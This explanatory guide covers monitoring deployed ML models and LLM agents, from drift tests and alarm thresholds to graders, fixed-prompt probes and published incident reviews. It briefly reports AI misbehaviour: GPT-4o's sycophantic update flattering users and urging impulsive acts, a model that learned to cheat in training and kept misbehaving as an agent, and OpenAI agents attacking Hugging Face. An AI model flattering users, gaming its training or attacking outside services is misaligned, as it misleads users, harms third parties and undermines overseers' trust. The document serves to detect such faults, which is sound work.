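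As in a staged rollout, the shop can divide the 1% false-alarm rate among its tests, which is called a Bonferroni correction. This brings the chance of any false alarm back down to about 1% a day, but it also makes the tests less sensitive. With 2,160 refunds in each period, the smallest gap that sets off the KS alarm rises from about 0.050 to 0.070.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Singh (2026) measured how often five detectors gave false alarms under daily monitoring. The data were about 30,000 census records with 14 features. At first, each simulated day's batch came from the same records as the reference, so every alarm was false. Singh then gradually raised the ages in the new batches over ten days to test whether the detectors would catch the change. All results are averages over five runs.

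| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Drift days with an alarm, ages up 5 years (batches of 200) | Ages up 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, alarm at 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
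| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

The last three detectors compare all the features together. Adversarial validation does this by training a classifier to tell new records from old ones, and signals drift if the classifier does well.

PSI does poorly on small batches partly because chance alone raises it. For a feature with ten equal bins and a large reference set, the average PSI due to chance is about nine divided by the batch size. That is 0.045 for a batch of 200 but 0.18 for a batch of 50, which is just under the alarm level, so with several such features at least one will usually exceed it. The shop's daily batches are large enough to avoid this problem, but its hourly ones aren't.

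The low false-alarm rate for the KS test needs more caution. Fourteen independent features, each tested at the 5% level, would give a false alarm on about half of all days. Singh reports false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 without a Bonferroni correction, and exactly the same figures with one, although Singh writes that the correction reduced false alarms substantially. The software may have applied the correction both times, because Singh used the Alibi Detect library, whose KS detector automatically divides the threshold by the number of features, according to its documentation. If it did, both sets of figures come from a corrected test and can't show how much the correction helps. False alarms are also likely to be more frequent in practice, because real data include weekends and sales, which random draws from a fixed set of records leave out.

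### What monitoring teams do

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, more than a third of them in Pakistan. Of the 91, 77% monitored their systems in use. Finding and fixing a problem took one or two days according to 44% of respondents, and three days or more according to about 40%. A fault that cost the shop $3,300 an hour would cost about $240,000 in three days.

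Only 34% of the participants, about 31 people, answered a question about the difficulties of monitoring. Of the difficulties they described, 40% concerned extra work, including alert fatigue from false alarms, and 31% concerned setting up monitors, including choosing thresholds. The survey doesn't give a separate figure for alert fatigue, so it's unclear how common it is.

Leest and colleagues ran focus groups that give a more detailed picture from fewer organisations. The 37 participants came from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail, and met in seven sessions. Teams recorded statistics on their models' predictions in six of the sessions, on the inputs at the moment of prediction in five, and on the actions that followed in four. Teams in only two sessions reported systematic checks on the source data, where many faults begin.

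Participants in two sessions said broad monitoring had produced many false positives. One team reduced them by acting only when several signals changed together, for example when a feature had more missing values and the model's predictions also shifted. At the shop, a rise in "lost" parcels would matter more if the model's risk scores changed on the same day.

Finding the cause of a shift was often harder than detecting one. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in the intake of source data. Another discovered after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. Teams kept a history of versions and settings, but one participant said nobody automatically matched it with changes in the data. The shop could do this with little effort by marking every release, price list and policy change on the same chart as its drift statistics.

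### Input drift and lost accuracy

Input monitoring is attractive because it doesn't require correct answers, which may arrive weeks later or never. But the evidence is mixed on whether input drift reliably means the model has become less accurate.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed an unchanged fraud-detection model through four successive periods. The model's F1 score fell by 24% to 30%. The researchers found no significant change in the relation between inputs and fraud, so they conclude that input drift alone caused the decline. But F1 also depends on how common fraud is, and fraud became rarer during the study. The score fell most sharply when the frequency of fraud did. Suppose a detector catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. If 2% of payments are fraudulent, 62% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% are fraudulent, 45% of its flags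 are correct. Its F1 score therefore falls even though it distinguishes fraudulent from honest payments as well as before. This effect may explain some of the decline in the study.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that looks for tumours in images of tissue. They used three hospitals with the same type of scanner as a reference and compared them with two hospitals that had different scanners. Both of these showed large input drift, about 25 times the normal variation on two of the measures. An alarm based on input drift would have gone off at both, but the model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first and rose slightly at the second, even though drift at the second was about twice as large on one measure.

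The model's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy. Its predictions moved closer to 50% where accuracy fell and further from 50% where accuracy held up. Guan and Zhou tested 20 batches from each hospital, but batches from the same hospital share a scanner and a staining method, so the results are closer to two independent pieces of evidence than to 40. A model can also be confidently wrong. *Sequential harmful shift detection without labels* (2024) offers a more formal statistical test, which estimates the model's errors and is designed to sound an alarm only for harmful shifts.

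Input monitoring can find real changes that nobody reported to the team running the model. Clalit, an Israeli health service, uses a model with 48 features to predict which patients will need hospital care. Noori and colleagues report that in mid-2023 its monitor detected a shift in the results of one blood test, caused by a new testing kit that Clalit's laboratories had adopted in March. The model used each patient's latest result, so the shift built up gradually as patients had new tests. A message from the laboratories in March would have alerted the team sooner than any statistic could, and the shop should likewise ask its courier for notice of changes.

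*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. A drift detector picked up the first wave of COVID-19, with some delay, while the model's average AUROC stayed about the same. The drift may have been harmless, but averages can also hide damage. When the researchers changed the mix of patients between hospital sites, scores averaged over all the diagnoses moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual diagnoses moved more.

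Their detector was also more sensitive to some changes than to others. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in those over 65. When the researchers raised the share of men, the detector needed 4,000 images and a 40% increase to give an alarm, and with 500 images it never gave one. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

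Kore and colleagues suggest using input drift to decide when to collect new labels. This seems right, since a team should measure accuracy after an alarm rather than assume that it has fallen. The team also needs some labels when there is no alarm, because concept drift may leave the inputs unchanged.

### Labelling a small sample

Suppose staff check 50 randomly chosen refunds a day, or 350 a week, whatever score the model gave them. If the model is normally wrong on about 4% of refunds, they should find about 14 errors a week. An alarm set at 24 errors would sound by chance in fewer than one week in a hundred. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the alarm would have about an 80% chance of sounding in the first week. At a minute per refund, the checks take less than six hours a week.

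The sample has to include refunds the model classified as safe, since staff would otherwise never see the unsafe ones it missed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes the same check for chest X-rays, with radiologists reading a random selection of those an AI system has classified as normal. A second model can assess many more cases with little extra work, and human labels on a few of them can correct its errors. The glide-py software tutorial *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* demonstrates this on weekly batches of simulated conversations.

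Dividing the sample into groups is also worthwhile. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a model that predicts who has public health insurance. The model was trained on data from people in Nebraska, and its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average when researchers applied it to people in Louisiana. Its AUROC there was 0.69 overall but 0.59 in one of the worst-affected groups. The shop could label extra refunds from its newest region or product line, because a sample of 350 a week may include only a few from each.

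### Choosing alarms

The shop can limit its drift tests to the ten of its 200 features that affect the model's scores most. Testing these at the 1% level will give about one false alarm every ten days, instead of two a day. It should also test the distribution of the scores, since many faults upstream eventually change them. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) reports that a widely used sepsis model began to raise more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A simple count of alerts would have shown this increase.

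The shop can run fixed checks on the other 190 features, such as whether a delivery date is missing or in the future. These checks rarely give false alarms, because a future date is wrong no matter how many features the shop tests.

MLflow's *Alerts in ML Monitoring*, a guide from an open-source software project, recommends paging someone immediately when a data job fails but sending only a message when some measures stay high. Drift statistics usually warrant only a message. The shop might call the engineer on duty if the courier's file is unreadable or half its dates are missing, but discuss a slow rise in order values at a weekly meeting.

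*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends detecting gradual drift with a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small differences. Suppose 2.0% of refunds normally lack a delivery date, chance moves the daily figure by about 0.3 points, and the true rate rises to 2.3%. An alarm that sounds only when one day's figure is 0.9 points away from 2.0% would take 44 days on average to sound. A CUSUM keeps a running total of each day's excess over 2.0%, subtracts 0.15 points a day as an allowance for chance, and never lets the total fall below zero. If its alarm sounds when the total reaches 1.5 points, it would take about ten days. Either alarm would sound by chance about once a year or less.

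### Retraining, rolling back or waiting

An alarm should lead first to a look at the labelled sample and the list of recent changes. The response then depends on the cause:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The courier's feed is broken or late | Repair the feed, send affected refunds to staff, and keep the faulty records out of the training data |
| The shift began with the shop's own release | Roll back the release |
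| A sale or holiday explains the shift, and errors are at their usual level | Wait, and record the event next to the alarm |
| The shop has changed its returns policy | Put the new rule in ordinary software until there are enough new labels to retrain |
| The shift has lasted and errors have risen | Retrain on recent labelled cases, then treat the result as a new candidate |

Automatic retraining can make a passing problem worse. One participant told Leest and colleagues that temporary events often affected the team's training data. The model would adapt to an event, the pattern would disappear, and performance would fall. A model retrained during a two-week courier strike may learn that late parcels are normal, then be out of date again when deliveries recover. Waiting leaves the outdated model in use, so the shop should set a date to reconsider retraining and have staff check more of the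 risky refunds until then.

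## Detecting changes in how a language model or agent behaves

PSI and the KS test work on the shop's refund-checking model because its inputs are numbers and categories. The support agent, however, reads and writes sentences. The shop can measure features such as length, language and topic, but these are almost the same for "it has arrived" and "it hasn't arrived". Input statistics also can't show a change in the agent itself. If the supplier alters the model overnight, customers will send the same kinds of message the next morning but get different answers.

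Teams therefore watch what the agent does, using four main signals:

| Signal | What it can detect | What it misses | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts sent to the live service | A change in the model, prompt or tools, even if nobody at the shop released anything | Situations outside the fixed set | Minutes to a day |
| Automatic grading of sampled conversations | Known kinds of misbehaviour with real customers | Faults that nobody wrote a grading rule for, or that are too rare for the sample | Hours to a day |
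| Outcomes, such as reversed refunds and reopened cases | Bad results in the shop's own records, whatever the agent wrote | Customers who give up after a wrong refusal | Days to weeks |
| Complaints | Anything that annoys customers, including faults nobody foresaw | Errors that customers don't notice or that favour them | Hours to weeks |

### Running fixed prompts against the live service

The shop can write test conversations with known right answers and send them through the whole live agent every hour or every day. The made-up customers in these conversations need their own accounts, and the refund tool must record their refunds without paying them. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the score comes from either the system or chance.

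*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to tell these apart. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether a model declines money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Kaplan first compared each model with itself, as is done with the two identical copies in a shadow deployment. Across 40 model set-ups, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

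Kaplan's test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors, which was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Detecting a change half that size equally often would take four times as many questions, 120 instead of 30. Rewording existing questions helps less, because a model tends to answer all the wordings alike. The grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better grader.

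A single overall score can hide a change in behaviour. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the total score for seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same, although two of the seven clearly changed. The shop should keep separate scores for refunds, the returns policy and customers' data.

Changing a model's settings can also change its behavior. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its score on the 30 questions was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, the score was 30 points lower, and the share of harmful answers to new medical questions rose from 2% to 42%. Kaplan caused this damage on purpose, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary updates cause similar damage. But a team that turns down reasoning to save money should first run its fixed prompts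 at the new setting.

The set should also include conversations with gaps of over an hour, to catch faults like Anthropic's caching bug.

### How a supplier's model can change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that hosted models change. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on several tasks, including identifying whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy on that task fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version did not follow an instruction to think step by step.

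The first version of the paper reported a much steeper fall in accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%, but it tested only prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton tried 500 composite numbers for *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was really checking. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later made half their numbers composite, and the March version still did well, probably because many of the new numbers were even or ended in 5, which made them easy. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors.

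The two critics also objected that the paper had marked code as a failure if the model put ordinary text around it, without checking whether the code worked. They saw a change in behaviour but no evidence that the model had become less capable. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. But a change in behaviour can disrupt a company that builds on a model as much as a loss of capability can. For example, the shop's refund software might fail if the model began giving the refund amount inside a friendly sentence.

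OpenAI had labelled the March and June models as separate versions, but behaviour can also change under one name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5 run in August and October 2025 under the same API name. In August, behaviours that the test counts as negative were about ten times as common as positive ones, and by October the ratio had reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, but GPT-4o scored about the same in both, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal.

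A much cheaper test can show that something has changed, though not what. Before a model writes each token (a word or part of one), it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some suppliers report the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the letter "x" every hour and compared the average logarithms of the reported probabilities from one day to the next. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for an hourly test on 100 algebra questions.

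The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular supplier, for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four affected models that anyone can download, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers asked four suppliers about some of the changes, but two never replied and two declined to give details, so nobody has confirmed them.

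Only 23% of the endpoints on one large marketplace report these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without them by finding prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied. Even a tiny change in the model then changes how often each token appears in the output. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, they found eight lasting changes. One of these occurred because the supplier had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model, according to its public changelog.

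Either test could raise an alarm because of new hardware that makes no difference to customers, so when one does, the shop should run its own fixed prompts at once. The 2026 paper mentions DailyBench, a project that tested five models on a standard benchmark but stopped after 40 days because of the cost, which was $5 a day. A shop that might lose $3,300 an hour can easily afford that.

Many suppliers now let customers pin a version by requesting a fixed release instead of a general name, which the supplier can point at newer releases. According to Kaplan, the August and October tests used a general name, ChatGPT-5. Pinning prevents that kind of surprise and gives the shop time to test the next version as a candidate.

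A pinned model can still behave differently if the supplier changes the serving software or hardware, stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money, or sends requests to a badly configured server. The supplier can also retire the version. In 2023, OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months. The shop would have more control if it ran a downloaded model on its own machines, but it would then have to maintain them.

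Some variation in behaviour is normal even without a new release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within the life of one ChatGPT model than between one model and the next, although the largest shifts came with new models. OpenAI edited its system prompts during those periods, which may explain part of the variation.

### Grading conversations when misbehaviour is rare

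A second language model can read real conversations and flag the bad ones. Suppose the agent misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, and the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of good conversations. Of 100,000 conversations in a day, 10 are bad and the grader flags nine of them. It also flags about 500 of the 99,990 good ones. The share of flags that are real is

9 ÷ (9 + 500) ≈ 1.8%

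The grader is right more than 99% of the time, but there are so many good conversations that its false flags far outnumber the real cases. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one good conversation in 11,000.

The false flags also hide trends. If misbehaviour doubled, the daily count of flags would rise from 509 to 518, but chance moves that count by about 23 either way (one standard deviation). It would take about 25 days for the extra flags to add up to two standard deviations of the total count.

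A second check on the flagged conversations can help a great deal, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In this table, each second check keeps 90% of the real cases, and staff take two minutes to read a conversation:

| Check before staff review | Flags a day | Real cases among them | Share real | Reading time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader only | 509 | 9 | 1.8% | 17 hours |
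| Plus a second check that passes 2% of false flags | 18 | 8 | 45% | 36 minutes |
| Plus a second check that passes 50% of false flags | 258 | 8 | 3% | 9 hours |

Asking a similar model the same question may produce results like those in the last row, because whatever confused the first grader may also confuse the second. A check that uses different evidence, such as looking for a promised refund in the ledger, is more likely to produce the results in the middle row. It costs little to run on 509 conversations, but it misses about one more bad conversation a day. It also makes trends easier to see. If misbehaviour doubled, flags would rise from 18 to 26, almost two standard deviations in a single day.

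Staff could read all 509 flagged conversations instead, but that would take more than two full-time employees. They would see about 55 false alarms for every real case and would probably get used to dismissing them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that human overseers miss errors and can add new ones. The shop can measure how often staff miss errors by mixing known bad conversations into the flagged ones. It should test the grader the same way, because staff would have to read about 100,000 unflagged conversations to find one it had missed.

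Grading a random 2% of conversations costs much less than grading them all. This sample would include about 40 cases a day of a fault that affects one conversation in 50, but only one case every five days of a fault that affects one in 10,000. To find rare refund faults, the shop could grade every conversation in which the agent issues or promises a refund. These conversations make up slightly more than 2% of the total.

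Kaplan argues that a grader's constant biases cancel out when comparing scores from before and after a change, unless the change is one the grader can't detect at all. The comparison works only if the grader stays the same, so the shop should pin the grader's version too, and run the old and new graders on the same stored conversations before switching.

### Tracing outcomes and complaints to a version

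Reversed refunds and reopened cases show what happened after the conversation ended, but they take time to appear. Suppose that, with either version, 1% of cases reopen within two days and 3% within two weeks. If the shop compares the share of all cases reopened so far, a version released two days ago will seem three times as good as the old one. The shop should compare both versions at the same age, for example by counting only cases that reopen within two days.

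Complaints can also mislead. In 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor report that sceptics thought users were instead noticing more of the model's limitations as they used it more. News coverage can have a similar effect. If complaints rise while scores on the fixed prompts stay about the same, the agent may not have changed, or the prompts may not test for the fault, so staff still need to read the complaints.

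Grouping complaints by version helps to find the cause. Suppose they rise from 2,000 to 2,300 a day while half of all conversations, chosen at random, use a new prompt:

| Prompt | Conversations | Complaints | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| New | 50,000 | 1,300 | 2.6% |

Chance would typically produce a difference of about 48 complaints between the groups, so a difference of 300 is strong evidence that the new prompt is the cause. If each group had 1,150 complaints, the cause would more likely be something both groups share, such as the supplier's model or the courier's feed.

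To compare complaints between versions, the shop has to label every conversation with the versions of the model, prompt, tools and settings, and link each complaint to the conversation it concerns. It should count a Friday complaint about Monday's answer against Monday's version. If every customer moves to a new version at once, the shop can compare only before and after, when other things may also have changed. Unless the old version has a fault that makes it unsafe to keep using, the shop can leave a random 5% of customers on it for two weeks, which would provide 5,000 conversations a day for comparison.

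### Judging an agent over a whole task

Suppose a customer reports a late parcel, and the agent gives her a $20 credit. Two days later the parcel still hasn't come, so the agent refunds the $40 she paid. The parcel then arrives, and the agent sends her a return label and closes the case when she promises to use it. Each step follows the policy. But if she never returns the parcel, she keeps the goods and $60 in credit and refunds, and nobody at the shop will be reminded to follow up because the case is closed.

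More generally, Xiao and colleagues explain that the effects of an agent's actions add up over many steps, so harm can result even when each action looks harmless. Their system therefore inspects the agent's surroundings, such as which files now exist, as well as the text. Kasneci and Kasneci add that an agent with a memory may store something false in one conversation and treat it as fact in a later one. A grader that reads only the later conversation would see an agent acting sensibly on its notes.

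Scores for single steps also make an agent look more reliable than it is. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 20 steps, about 18% of tasks contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of good steps will flag almost 10% of flawless 20-step tasks.

The shop should give each customer problem a case number that carries over between conversations. When the case closes, a check can compare the order, the payments and the location of the goods with what the policy allows. In this example, it would find two payments and no returned parcel. This check comes too late to prevent harm, so irreversible actions still need a check beforehand.

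Fixed prompts for testing an agent should also include whole tasks. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a model that had learned to cheat in training. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

### Privacy and diagnosis

Engineers need to read conversations to find out what went wrong, but customers write about their addresses, their health and their money. Deleting the text quickly protects customers but can destroy the evidence. If the shop deletes conversations after a week, a customer who complains about a missing refund after two weeks has no transcript to support the complaint.

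Removing personal details before grading can hide privacy leaks. If the agent shows one customer another's address and software replaces every address with the word "ADDRESS", the leak looks like a normal reply. The shop can solve this by comparing each address with the customer's account before removing it, and storing only whether they matched.

If the shop grades conversations only from customers who have consented, as Williams and colleagues did, grading will also miss any fault that affects only the other customers. Such a fault will show up only in outcomes and complaints.

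A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text of conversations for 30 days, and the version labels, tool calls and refund amounts for a year. If someone complains, staff would keep the full conversation until they have resolved the complaint. Reviewers would normally see a copy without names or addresses, and the system would record who opened the original and why.

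## What incident reviews show about which checks caught failures

After a serious failure, some companies publish an incident review, an account of what failed, why the checks missed it and what will change. Three of these reviews, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, give enough dates and detail to follow a fault from release to repair.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

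OpenAI had run several checks before the release:

- Offline evaluations of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.
- In a small A/B test, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem.

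OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and launched. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured the kind of approval the model had been trained to win. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward signals, and the A/B test counted the same kind of rating. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new ratings signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

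In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI also calls the launch the wrong decision, and has committed to blocking future launches on the basis of qualitative evidence, even when the metrics look good.

That seems right for this case, but it doesn't show how reliable testers' hunches are in general. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If such false alarms came with every other update, blocking a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy would stop at least half of all updates. A less disruptive rule is to delay the launch until the testers have given examples of what bothers them and someone has turned those into a test. Fifty prompts in which a user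 proposes something foolish and asks for encouragement might well have exposed this fault within a day.

A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people to the flattering model. It might not have revealed the fault any sooner, since a small group of users had already tried the model and liked it.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In August and September 2025, three bugs in the software that serves Anthropic's models made some of Claude's answers worse. Before a release, the company normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, engineers made spot checks, and a small canary group got the change first. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the bugs got past all of this:

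- On 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model began going to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, and it sent more requests to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% went astray.
- On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip made the models occasionally produce tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code.
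- On 25 or 26 August (the review gives both dates), new code for choosing each token exposed a fault in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip. The model sometimes lost its most probable next token. An older workaround had been hiding this fault, and engineers had removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not at first connect the jump with that day's load-balancing change.

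An average score could miss the first bug. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of answers normally fail a quality check and that this doubles to 20% for requests sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.08%. Detecting that rise takes about 2.2 million answers in each group, by the same formula that gave 14,000 conversations for a rise in complaints. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, it takes about 5,900.

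Comparing the two groups directly would take only about 200 misrouted requests and 200 others, which is a strong reason to record which server handled each request and to compare quality between servers.

Some users could notice the bug more easily than anyone looking at averages. The routing was "sticky", so after a request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users got a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

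The evaluations could also miss faults because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still pass. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, and these might have contained the examples they needed. The compiler fault was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

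Anthropic deployed a routing fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September. It reversed the change behind the stray characters on 2 September. It rolled back the token-selection code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the same bug. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there as a precaution.

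A longer soak period might not have caught the routing bug while it was still rare. The bug became 20 times as common more than three weeks after it appeared, because of a separate change that looked harmless. A canary shows only how common a fault is while the canary is running. Anthropic's plan to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems addresses this problem better than a longer canary would.

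### Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code

The three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026 got past the checks in different ways. Anthropic's tests had shown that reducing reasoning effort led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged this a good trade, so the reduction wasn't really a missed fault. It told users about the change in a message inside the product.

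After Anthropic changed the default effort setting in Claude Code, users soon said that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the new default, and after 34 days Anthropic changed it back. The tests had measured the loss correctly, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind. More tests of the same kind would not have corrected that misjudgment, but trying the new default on some users and asking which they preferred might have.

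The bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning is a clearer case of checks failing. It passed human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole product, and everyday use by staff. Many staff were using a version meant for testing new features instead of the public one. An internal experiment with message queues also made the bug hard to reproduce. An unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and the bug lasted 15 days.

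Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the change that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which change to examine. The reviewer would be much less useful if it also flagged hundreds of harmless changes, and Anthropic does not report how many it flags.

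After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, retested, and found that the limit on answer length was causing harm. In this case an internal test found the fault, but only after complaints had prompted staff to investigate.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said some of the changes had been for users' benefit. Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it had not been open. Nolan also cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, who said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks.

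Nobody can compare that figure with the 3% drop on one of Anthropic's evaluations without knowing Kennedy's method. But the figure shows that customers can keep their own measurements of a supplier's product rather than wait for the supplier to admit a problem.

### Comparing the seven faults

This table counts days from each fault's release. For the infrastructure bugs, "noticed" refers to when Anthropic started to investigate or identified the bug.

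| Fault | What the checks had shown | Who noticed | Days to notice | Days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | Good offline and A/B results; some expert testers uneasy | Staff watching early use and user feedback | 3 | About 5 |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | No problem in benchmarks, spot checks or canary | Users, in early August | About 3 weeks | 30 to first fix; 42 to finish on Anthropic's platform |
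| Claude produces stray characters | No problem | Not stated | At most 8 | 8 |
| Claude loses its likeliest next token | No problem | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5; user reports for Opus 3 | At most 10 for Haiku 3.5 | 9 or 10 for Haiku 3.5; 17 or 18 for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits | Users | "Soon" after release | 34 |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | No problem in code review, tests or staff use | Users | No date given; over a week to confirm the cause | 15 |
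| Claude Code's answers are too short | No problem in several weeks of tests | Staff, while investigating complaints | At most 4 | 4 |

Much of the delay came before anyone had identified the cause. OpenAI took three days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o and about two to reverse it. Anthropic received complaints about its infrastructure for roughly three weeks before it opened an investigation. A faster rollback would have helped in both cases, but investigating the early complaints sooner would have saved much more time with the infrastructure bugs.

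This is hard because a company with many users always gets complaints. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of the shop's conversations and one in ten of those customers complains because of it. The shop gets 80 extra complaints a day on top of its usual 2,000, which typically varies by about 45 either way by chance. One day's figure would prove little, but over a week the extra 560 would be nearly five times the typical chance variation, provided that nothing else had changed. A team that adds up complaints by week as well as by day could therefore find such a fault well before three weeks had passed.

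Sometimes the people who notice a failure are not customers of the company responsible. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that the agents were its own. This timeline comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

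In several cases, a measure improved because of the fault. Users' approval rose when GPT-4o flattered them, and Anthropic got the shorter waits and shorter answers it wanted from Claude Code. The infrastructure bugs were an exception because they improved nothing. If the shop changes its agent to finish conversations sooner, the average length will fall even if the agent does it by granting every refund, so the stop rules also need to cover wrong refunds.

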